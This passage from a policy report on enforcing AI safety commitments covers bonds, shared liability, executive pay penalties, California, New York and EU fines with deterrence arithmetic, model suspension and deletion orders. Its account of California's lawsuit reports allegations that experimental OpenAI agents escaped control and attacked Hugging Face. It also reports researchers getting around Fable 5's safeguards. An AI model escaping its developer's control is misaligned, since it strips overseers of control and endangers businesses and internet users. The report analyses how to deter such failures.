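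An unplugged well is also easy to find, and its owner can't deny it exists. A bond guarantees payment after someone proves a breach, but it doesn't help anyone discover that a developer skipped a safety test.

### Why bonds are often too small

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1993) identifies three obstacles to using bonds. A party that stands to keep the bond may claim a breach that did not happen (moral hazard), companies may not have the cash to post a bond, and the law may restrict what people can agree to forfeit. A statute and a neutral panel would help with the first and third obstacles, but not with the shortage of cash.

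James Boyd's *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (2001) reviewed American rules on financial guarantees and concluded that they improve deterrence and the recovery of costs, but that regulators could design and apply them better. Some rules let a company meet the requirement by showing that its own finances are sound. This guarantee can disappear when the company gets into trouble, which is when the public needs it. AI developers' finances can change very quickly, so a regulator should not accept a balance sheet in place of a bond.

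Even where companies must provide real money, governments often ask for too little:

- In 2019 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that 84% of the federal bonds it could link to wells were probably too low to cover the full clean-up.
- Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that bonds in 11 of 13 states would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.
- Environment Texas' *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), a report by a campaign group, says that bonds from bankrupt companies paid for less than 16% of what Texas spent on plugging wells in the 2015 fiscal year.

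A later rule can also undo a reform that raised bond amounts. *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026), by the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, reports that under the old federal minimums the average bond was $2,122 per well, while clean-up cost about $71,000. A rule proposed in 2026 would bring back minimums set in the 1950s and 1960s. Legislators regulating AI could make such a reversal less likely by tying the bond to the developer's sales in the statute, so that it rises as sales grow without a new decision.

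Companies can also transfer a liability to someone who can't pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies. After a transfer, wells produce about as much as before but are less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could similarly put a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets. The bond should therefore stay in place until the new owner has provided an equal one, and the parent company should remain liable.

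### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its risk, which a formula would estimate from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The idea comes from US state insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer.

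The scheme would make more money available. Suppose five developers have $20 billion each, and one causes the $200 billion disaster. It pays $20 billion, and the other four owe $45 billion each but can pay only $20 billion. The victims receive $100 billion instead of $20 billion. However, half the loss remains unpaid and all five companies are bankrupt, so a real scheme would probably need to limit each company's share.

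Friedman also argues that developers would monitor one another because each could lose money if a rival is careless. They might agree on audits, share safety tools or set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done. The insurer could charge careless members more.

Developers have a reason to monitor each other, but it may be too weak. In the example, suppose that watching a rival closely would reduce its chance of causing the disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, which would be worth $20 million to each of the other four developers. If the monitoring costs $50 million, none of them will pay for it alone, even though the total benefit to the four would be $80 million. A joint insurer could divide the cost among them, but only if the rivals agreed to join and let it inspect their work.

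Developers also guard their research from competitors, and a company that discovers that a rival skipped a test may have no power to stop the release. It might complain about the rival's safe models to slow the rival down, or keep quiet about real breaches so that the rival doesn't examine the company's own. Friedman suggests exempting joint safety agreements from competition law.

Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith (1997), in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking*, found that insurers' investments became riskier after states created the insurance associations that inspired the proposal. The increase was mostly among shareholder-owned insurers. This suggests that the associations' protection encouraged risk more than rivals' monitoring reduced it. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than insurers, so they might watch one another more closely, but nobody has tested this.

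Friedman would limit extra risk-taking by making the responsible company spend everything it has before the others pay. He also considers having the others pay before that point, because a bankrupt developer's technology might go to someone less careful. Their payments could then be loans that the responsible company had to repay.

Another weakness of the proposed formula is that it uses computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size much better than its care. A developer that skipped every safety test would owe no less than an equally large one that ran them all. The formula should include audit results, so that safer conduct lowers a company's share. Even with this change, the scheme would apply only after a court had held someone liable for a catastrophe. It would do nothing about a breach that caused no harm, or about a disaster after which no one could collect.

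### Penalties for the people who decide

Shareholders bear the loss from a fine or a forfeited bond, so an executive may still gain by skipping a safety test to earn a $5 million bonus. Even an executive who owns 0.1% of the company would lose only about $2 million from a $2 billion forfeiture.

Executives can do well financially even when their company fails. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen on large oil and gas bankruptcies between 2018 and 2020, quotes a governance specialist's complaint that in some bankruptcies "the executives do very well". It also says that the companies had bought bonds for less than 20% of their own estimates of their environmental liabilities.

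Deferred pay works like a bond. The company awards an executive money now but pays it years later, and cancels it if a breach comes to light. If a breach would earn the executive a $5 million bonus and has a 25% chance of being punished, the executive must have $20 million at risk to offset the bonus. A longer delay can reduce this sum by giving investigators more time to prove a breach. If they would prove 10% of breaches within one year and 25% within five, a one-year delay would require $50 million at risk, compared with $20 million for a five-year delay.

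Companies often defer pay in shares, which can reward executives for a safety breach. If a breach raises the company's value by 3%, an executive with $20 million in deferred shares gains $600,000 unless someone proves the breach. Deferring a fixed sum of money avoids this. In either case, the contract must cancel the deferred pay if the company breaches a safety commitment, because delaying pay does not by itself penalise anyone.

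A clawback requires an executive to return money the company has already paid. It is harder to enforce, since the executive may have spent the money or may fight the claim in court. Banks and listed companies already follow both kinds of rule. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators came to require banks to spread part of senior managers' bonuses over at least seven years, though they shortened this period in 2025. Banks must also be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them.

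Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses that executives received because of accounting errors, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The companies may not reimburse the executives for what they repay. A similar rule for AI developers would need the same ban on reimbursement but a different trigger, because skipping a safety test doesn't make a company's accounts wrong.

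Personal certification requires a named executive to sign a statement that the company has met its obligations. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company must certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they did so wilfully. An AI law could require the chief executive and the head of safety to certify before each release that the promised tests had taken place, so that neither could easily claim not to have known that tests were skipped.

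The threat of prison also matters because executives can be judgment-proof too. An executive with $30 million can't pay a $50 million penalty. Shavell notes that criminal penalties may deter people who would take too little care if only their assets were at stake, but that they also burden society. Careful people could also leave the job if an honest mistake might lead to prosecution, so a law should punish only those who knew that a certificate was false or deliberately avoided finding out.

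Regulators sometimes penalise individual executives. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. He kept his job, which suggests that an executive in his position could bear the penalty.

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies manipulated their accounts less but more often changed real business decisions, such as how much to spend on research, to improve reported profits. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) found a similar shift at companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily. AI executives might likewise ensure that every promised test takes place but choose easier tests. The certificate should therefore name the tests and state that an outside laboratory chose them.

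Research on the 2008 crisis also gives reason for caution. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders'. The executives lost a great deal on their own shares, so many had probably misjudged the risk. However, Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010) calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers in bonuses and share sales. Longer deferral would have kept more of that money at risk. Deferral would probably deter skipped safety tests better than bad investments, because an executive can misjudge a model's danger but knows whether the laboratory ran the test.

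## Statutory fines for frontier AI developers

The main AI safety laws so far rely on fines, though legislators could also require AI developers to post bonds or claw back bonuses. A fine doesn't depend on a customer noticing the breach, and the penalty rule for contracts doesn't limit it, so a legislature could set it at the full break-even sum. American states have instead chosen maximum fines that the largest developers earn back in less than an hour. The European Union allows much larger fines, but it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

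### Laws in force and bills under discussion

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) reproduces the penalty clause, which allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and lets only the attorney general sue for it.

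New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's bill text, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

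Large developers must also register with New York and share the cost of the office that supervises them. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A company that fails to register can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Chip Dispatch adds that an Illinois law, SB 315, will take effect in 2027.

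At the end of October 2026, two New York legislators introduced a tougher bill, the RAISE Act 2.0. It would keep the same two fines but impose them for every day of a violation, according to PYMNTS. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, reports that it would also require state-licensed outside examiners and quarterly reports on how much of a company's AI research its own models carry out. The bill would cover any frontier developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including companies that the $500 million revenue threshold leaves out because they have nothing on sale yet.

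The table compares these measures with the EU's AI Act, a Californian bill that failed and a federal proposal.

| Law or bill | Status | Main duty | Maximum fine | Counting unit | Does the gain affect the amount? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million | Violation | Not expressly; severity does |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Violation | Not expressly; severity does |
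| RAISE Act 2.0 | Bill from October 2026 | Adds outside examiners and reports on automated research | $1 million, then $3 million | Day of violation | Only indirectly, since a longer breach costs more |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Applies since August 2025, though many of the duties start later | Avoid banned practices; meet the rules for AI systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | Infringement | Yes, as an aggravating or mitigating factor |
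| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Applies since August 2026 | Meet the rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Infringement | Not expressly; gravity and duration do |
| California SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Write and follow a safety plan; be able to shut the model down | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Violation that causes harm or an imminent threat | No |
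| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal bill from September 2025 | Submit advanced models to government testing | No maximum; at least $1 million | Day of violation | No |

For large companies, the higher of the two EU sums applies. National authorities impose most fines under Article 99. The European Commission imposes those under Article 101, which matter most here because they cover the duty to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models. Oddly, as the last column shows, a national authority that fines a company over an AI system must consider what the company earned or saved by the breach, but the Commission has no such instruction when it fines a frontier developer. The Commission could still treat a large profit as part of the gravity of the infringement.

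The federal bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set a minimum fine instead of a maximum, so a judge could go as high as the break-even penalty, subject to the constitutional ban on excessive fines. Hawley also joined Senator Dick Durbin in proposing the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue developers over defective AI products. These lawsuits would compensate victims for harm, so a developer that skipped a test without hurting anyone would pay nothing. Mondaq notes that New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law in place of differing state ones. If Congress passed a law that overrode the states but set no fines of its own, American developers would face weaker penalties than they do now.

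### How the sums came down

SB 53's maximum penalty was once much higher, at $10 million, but amendments cut it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's legislature originally passed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the final version reduced both by 90%. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions a report that Hochul would have preferred a flat $1 million. A commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the remaining stakes "modest".

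Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts the fines in SB 1047, which rose with the cost of the computing power used to train a model, with the fixed $1 million ceiling that California eventually adopted. SB 1047 generally covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the ceiling for a first violation would have started at about $10 million and reached $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion. Training cost is a poor measure of what a developer gains from a breach, but it rises as the industry grows. The fixed ceiling will deter less every year unless legislators raise it.

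However, the bill's largest fines would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This was a serious weakness, because a developer that skipped a test would not have paid them if no such harm or threat resulted. SB 53 caps fines at a far lower amount, but the attorney general can seek them without showing that anybody was hurt.

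### How long a developer takes to earn the fine

The largest frontier developers take in tens of billions of dollars a year. The next table shows how long two companies with revenue running at $40 billion and $70 billion a year would need to take in each sum.

| Fine | At $40 billion a year | At $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, or a first RAISE violation) | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
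| $3 million (a later RAISE violation) | 39 minutes | 23 minutes |
| $90 million (a later violation under RAISE 2.0 that lasts 30 days) | 20 hours | 11 hours |
| $100 million (SB 1047, first violation, $1 billion of compute) | 22 hours | 13 hours |
| 3% of a year's revenue (Article 101) | 11 days | 11 days |
| 7% of a year's revenue (Article 99, banned practices) | 26 days | 26 days |

Even a fine of $3 million a day would take only 2.7% of the smaller company's daily revenue and 1.6% of the larger one's. A flat maximum also falls hardest on the smallest companies the law covers. A $1 million fine is more than 17 hours of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual sales, 80 times the burden on the company with $40 billion.

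These comparisons can overstate the fine if they use revenue figures from the press. For fast-growing companies, those figures are usually run rates, meaning the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. The EU's percentage applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, which can be far lower. For example, if a developer sold $12 billion last year and $3.3 billion last month, its run rate is about $40 billion. A fine of 3% of the run rate would be about $1.2 billion, or eleven days of current sales, but 3% of last year's turnover is $360 million, or a little over three days. If the Commission follows its practice in competition cases, it will use the last full year before its decision rather than the last year before the breach, so a slow investigation would raise the maximum fine for a growing company.

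A fine's share of revenue indicates whether it is large enough to matter to the company, but judging whether it deters a breach requires comparing it with what the company gained from the breach.

### What the fines would do to the profit from an early release

The earlier example of a model released six weeks early allows that comparison. The developer, which has sales of about $4 billion a year, skipped an outside test and gained $63.3 million after tax. Its legal framework included a promise to run the test, so skipping it was a violation. The comparison assumes that the developer has a 25% chance of being punished, that the authority always charges the maximum fine, and that the developer pays at once.

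| Rule | Maximum for the breach | Average payment | Average profit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.25 million | $63.1 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $0.75 million | $62.6 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation (42 days) | $42 million | $10.5 million | $52.8 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (3% of turnover) | $120 million | $30 million | $33.3 million |
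| RAISE Act 2.0, later violation (42 days) | $126 million | $31.5 million | $31.8 million |

The breach stays profitable under all of these fines. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it would be profitable even if the authorities caught every offender. The EU fine and the higher daily fine would remove the gain if the chance of punishment were a little over 50%, and audits and informers might raise it to that level.

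The total of a daily fine depends on when the violation ends. The table assumes that it ends after six weeks, when the test would have finished. If it lasts until the developer actually runs the test, and that takes a year, a first violation could cost $365 million, or about $91 million on average, and the breach would no longer be profitable. A daily fine can therefore deter more than its daily rate alone would, because it keeps growing while a breach stays hidden. But the law has to define the end of a violation clearly, or a court may choose the shorter period.

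For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine is $1.2 billion. If a breach had a 50% chance of leading to the full fine, the expected fine would cancel out a $600 million gain. At a 25% chance, the developer would still expect to make $300 million.

A fine of $1 million can still deter small breaches. With a 25% chance of punishment, the expected fine is $250,000, so no breach worth that much or less is profitable. Failing to publish a report that staff have already written may well be worth less than that. The fine will not deter a company from withholding a report that would scare away a large customer.

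### How many violations?

Most of these maximums apply to a single violation, so the total depends on how a court counts. SB 53 contains no rule for counting. Suppose a developer releases three models, and for each one it fails to publish the results of three risk assessments that its framework requires. A court could find three violations, one for each model, or nine, one for each missing result. If the developer also claimed to have followed its framework, the attorney general could add a false statement for each release and reach twelve. The ceiling is thus somewhere between $3 million and $12 million. (The Midas Project's September allegations against OpenAI, which also concern three releases, raise this question.)

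New York's higher fine for later violations is also ambiguous. If the attorney general sues over four skipped tests at once, the last three may count as "subsequent" violations, making the maximum total fine $10 million. But a judge might decide that a violation is subsequent only if it follows an earlier penalty, in which case the maximum would be $4 million.

Neither reading is likely to produce a fine close to the break-even penalty in Becker's calculation, which is $2.4 billion for a $600 million gain. A court would have to find 2,400 violations at $1 million each to reach that amount, which is hardly plausible for a rule that a developer breaks once per model.

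Older consumer laws set smaller fines per violation but can produce larger totals, because a company may deceive thousands of people with the same statement. California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual copies of instructions and marketing material as violations of that law and a related one, and the appeal court accepted more than 240,000 violations.

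The judge fined Johnson & Johnson $1,250 for each violation, half the maximum. Courts often impose much less than a statute allows. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require the fine to reflect severity, so a judge who reserved $1 million for the worst case would have to impose less for an ordinary one. EU fines must be proportionate, and Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments a developer has made under the Code of Practice. Companies also settle, usually for less than they might lose at trial. If the typical fine under SB 53 were half the $1 million maximum, a breach with a 25% chance of punishment would cost $125,000 on average.

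An authority may hesitate to impose severe penalties on companies that support its finances. California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This dependence might discourage the state from punishing either company severely, although it has sued OpenAI.

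### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it trained and tested experimental models, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later.

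The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". An internal policy is not normally enforceable, so the state connects it to OpenAI's assurances to customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. If those assurances were untrue, the state can challenge them as misleading.

The state brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which in California means something harmful that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm to businesses and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. If the court agrees, it can order OpenAI to end the nuisance.

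There is no separate claim under SB 53, although only the attorney general can seek fines under it. SB 53's definitions may partly explain this. A model's escape from its developer's control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the escape meets another of the law's tests, such as a catastrophe with more than $1 billion in damage. A developer's duty to follow its own rules also covers only its published framework, not every internal policy. The penalty clause provides only for fines, while under the Unfair Competition Law a court can also order a company to change its conduct. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

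The total penalty depends almost entirely on how many violations the court counts. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI and its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. Courts must impose a penalty for every act of unfair competition they find, according to the California Attorney General's complaint in an unrelated case, *People v. Hyundai*. They can set each penalty at any amount up to the $2,500 limit. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, roughly one for each loss of control that OpenAI has reported, the maximum would be $400,000, which is less than SB 53 allows for a single violation.

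If the court instead counted each Californian who relied on a misleading assurance as a violation, a million such people would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant. The Johnson & Johnson case gives the state some support for counting this way, but that company had given misleading documents to doctors and patients. Probably few of OpenAI's users have read what it wrote about the security of its test environments, so a court would probably count far fewer than a million.

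Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up the profits from the alleged misconduct. The most likely basis for this demand is a state law that took effect in 2024, which lets the attorney general seek disgorgement in such cases, with the money going to a fund for victims of consumer fraud. Before that, the demand would have been difficult because the Supreme Court of California held in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that the Unfair Competition Law allows courts to return money to the people it came from, but not to take a wrongdoer's other profits.

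The attorney general would still have to connect a profit to the misconduct. OpenAI wasn't selling the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, so its gain was presumably the money it saved on monitoring and isolation, plus any time it saved in developing its next products. A judge could calculate the money saved from the cost of the safeguards OpenAI added afterwards. The time saved may be worth much more, but it is hard to value for the same reasons that a lead over rivals is. If the state's case rests on misleading statements, it could try to claim part of the revenue from customers who believed them, but it would need evidence that safety assurances influenced their decision to buy.

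OpenAI says it is being singled out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned models since the attack. It has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state disputes that the company has been transparent, alleging that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

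Florida sued OpenAI earlier, in June 2026, over the risks of ChatGPT to its users. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state is asking for damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation, four times the Californian amount, and has also sued Sam Altman personally. Suing a chief executive personally addresses a weakness of corporate fines, which is that shareholders pay them. Florida may also find it easier to show many separate violations, because millions of people use ChatGPT.

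### Why the Federal Trade Commission can recover less

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has less power than California to take the profits companies make from deceptive business practices. For decades it relied on section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for an injunction. Courts interpreted this as also allowing them to order repayment.

The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's companies had made short-term loans on misleading terms, and the lower courts had ordered him to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously reversed the order. They held that Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions, and that Congress had provided for repayment elsewhere in the Act, with conditions that the FTC could not avoid by using Section 13(b) instead.

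Those conditions make recovery slow and uncertain. Unless the company has broken a specific FTC rule, the agency must first win an order against it in an administrative case. It must then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Even then, the court can only compensate consumers for their injury. If a developer falsely told customers that an outside laboratory had tested its model, but the model worked well, the customers' losses could be small and the developer might keep nearly all the money it made.

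The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement either. But once the company is under an order, each violation of that order can cost it more than $50,000, and each day a violation continues can count as a separate violation. The agency's investigation of several AI companies could therefore matter most if it leads to a settlement that requires a developer to keep its safety promises. Later breaches would then carry a fine, even if the promises had been voluntary.

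Congress could restore the FTC's power to seek disgorgement, which the agency lost in the *AMG* decision. It gave the Securities and Exchange Commission express authority to seek disgorgement in 2021, a few months before that decision. Until Congress does the same for the FTC, state attorneys general are in a better position to take the profits of a false safety claim, if their state's law allows it.

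### The first months of EU fines

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. No fine under Article 101 is publicly known, and one before the end of 2026 would have been very quick, because the Commission must first investigate, send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. Under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law for online platforms, the Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

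A developer can, however, also be fined for how it responds to an investigation. The Commission can request documents and information, and Article 101 applies the same 3% ceiling to incomplete or misleading answers and to refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model. The threat of these fines can help the Commission detect other breaches. When California accuses OpenAI of withholding information, it can ask a judge to enforce its subpoenas, but SB 53's penalty clause sets no fine for an incomplete or misleading answer. Under Article 101, the same conduct could in theory cost a company with $40 billion in turnover up to $1.2 billion.

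To fine a developer under Article 101, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. This may be hard to prove when the methods for testing a model are new and experts disagree about them. The EU's Court of Justice can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer with good lawyers will probably appeal, so the first fine may not be final until near the end of the decade.

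### Are modest fines defensible?

The best argument for the $1 million ceiling is that it became law. SB 1047 had much higher fines and was vetoed, but that is weak evidence that high fines keep a bill from becoming law. Newsom mainly objected that it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how risky their use was. New York's legislators got their law after agreeing to cut the fines by 90%. A small fine at least gives the attorney general a reason to read the frameworks and a way to bring a case.

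Supporters can also point out that these are mostly transparency laws. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident costs little, so a small fine is enough to make compliance worthwhile. Heavier fines could also encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks. Courts also have little experience with these duties. If the first judges misread a technical requirement, wrongly fining a company $1 million would do far less damage than wrongly fining it $1 billion.

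A fine can have consequences beyond the payment. A developer publicly found to have broken its safety framework may lose government contracts or alarm its insurers. New York's law does not let private citizens sue over a violation, but it preserves their rights under other laws, and a finding could help them prove a claim under one of those. Nobody has measured these effects for AI developers. They would probably be strongest for companies that sell to hospitals, banks and governments, and weak for companies whose customers mainly want the most capable model.

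However, the same maximum fine applies to every kind of violation. Under SB 53, a developer that files a report a week late and one that secretly skips a test for biological weapons both risk at most $1 million per violation. Severity can only reduce the fine below that maximum. The argument about transparency justifies a low maximum for late paperwork, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require developers to follow their frameworks, which can mean delaying a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A $1 million fine is so much smaller than the gain from breaking that requirement that a manager could reasonably treat it as a small fee.

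The low ceiling on fines might matter less if legislators raised it after seeing how the laws worked. The RAISE Act 2.0 shows that some are ready to raise it before the original act has taken effect. Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fox-Sowell that the summer's incidents and greater public awareness had strengthened the case for further regulation. But the bill would raise the fines without tying them to what a developer gains, and a fixed daily sum will shrink relative to those gains if the industry keeps growing.

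American law already ties some penalties to the offender's gain. A person who trades shares on inside information may have to surrender the profit and also pay a civil penalty of up to three times that profit. The maximum total is four times the gain, which is enough for the trader to break even on average if one breach in four is punished. A state could keep $1 million as the limit for late or incomplete documents and apply a similar rule to developers that skip a required test or hide its result. The attorney general would then have to prove the size of the gain, but only in the few cases where it is large enough to justify the effort.

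## Suspension, model deletion and enforced delay

A fine takes away only money, even if it is four times the gain. A developer that skips an eight-week test reaches the market eight weeks early, and after paying the fine it may still be ahead of the rivals that waited. Courts and regulators can instead make the developer delete the model or give up the time it gained.

### Why money may not undo a lead

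Suppose two developers are close to building the first AI system that can do a company's accounts without supervision. Most businesses will adopt whichever system arrives first, so the winner will earn $100 billion and the other developer $10 billion. If both finish their tests, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one skips its tests, its chance rises to 70%, which is worth $18 billion on average. If the chance of punishment is 25%, the penalty must be $72 billion to cancel out that gain. A developer with $20 billion in assets could pay that only if it won, so it would escape most of the penalty if it skipped the tests and lost.

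A fine also does nothing for a rival that waited to finish its safety tests. The money goes to the state, and the rival stays in second place. Its managers learn that careful developers lose, and they may well skip the next test themselves. An enforced delay that cancels the violator's lead would protect the companies that kept their promises.

How serious this is depends on how much of the market the winner takes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review of research on how people and AI systems interact, says AI development often rewards the winner far more than anyone else, but that several models may coexist by specialising in different jobs and price ranges. If the second developer in the example earned $60 billion instead of $10 billion, skipping the tests would be worth only $8 billion. At least two frontier developers already take in tens of billions of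 dollars a year, which suggests that coming second is not ruinous so far.

### Suspending a model's sale or use

A suspension temporarily stops a developer from selling or using a model. Like an injunction, it requires no estimate of the developer's gain, and it can take effect within hours.

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a model can be suspended, although it was not punishing a breach. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for a small group of partners, Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the government applied export controls to both, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*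 (2026). The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

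Demand for the model survived the suspension. In *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*, Sood (2026) describes people rushing to try it in July, and the company blamed its uneven rollout on unexpectedly high demand. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the order. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that few businesses had built it into their products by then, and Gartner also thought the short time on sale limited the suspension's impact. A suspension of the same length could cost a developer far more if its customers had relied on the model for a year and had a good alternative.

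A suspension that covers only sales still lets the developer use the model internally. If the model writes code for its successor, the developer can keep extending its lead during the suspension. An order meant to remove that lead must therefore also cover internal use, which is much harder to check from outside than sales.

If the breach was a skipped test, the suspension can end when a laboratory has completed the test and the developer has fixed any problems. This gives the developer a reason to cooperate.

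Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Withdrawal ends further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. The Commission can also ask the developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk. It can fine a developer that ignores any of these requests.

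The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a risk that could affect the whole EU, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. This turns a voluntary promise into an obligation that the developer can't revise alone.

Article 93 is meant to secure compliance and safety, and it does not require the Commission to take back time that a developer has gained. The Commission could have nearly the same effect by restricting an untested model until an eight-week test is complete. But the restriction would apply only in the EU, so a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue there would keep earning the other four-fifths elsewhere.

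### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy a model, and sometimes the data used to train it. The FTC has used such orders against companies that misused personal data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that algorithms are a product of the data they learned from, so a company that deleted only the data would keep most of the benefit.

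LaLonde, in *Explaining model disgorgement*, lists five of these cases. Mintz (2024), a law firm, describes another, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

| Year | Company | Conduct the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | Deceptively collecting data from Facebook users | The data, and algorithms that came from it "in whole or in part" |
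| 2021 | Everalbum, a photo storage app | Using customers' photos to develop face recognition, and keeping photos from closed accounts | The photos, and models developed with improperly used ones |
| 2022 | WW International and Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app | Collecting children's data without parental consent | The data, and algorithms derived from it |
| 2023 | Ring, a maker of home cameras | Letting staff watch private videos, and training algorithms on videos without consent | Videos it had unlawfully reviewed, and products derived from them |
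| 2023 | Edmodo, an education platform | Using children's data for advertising without valid parental consent | Data collected without consent, and models built on it |
| 2023 | Rite Aid | Using face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters | The images, and models derived from them "in whole or in part" |
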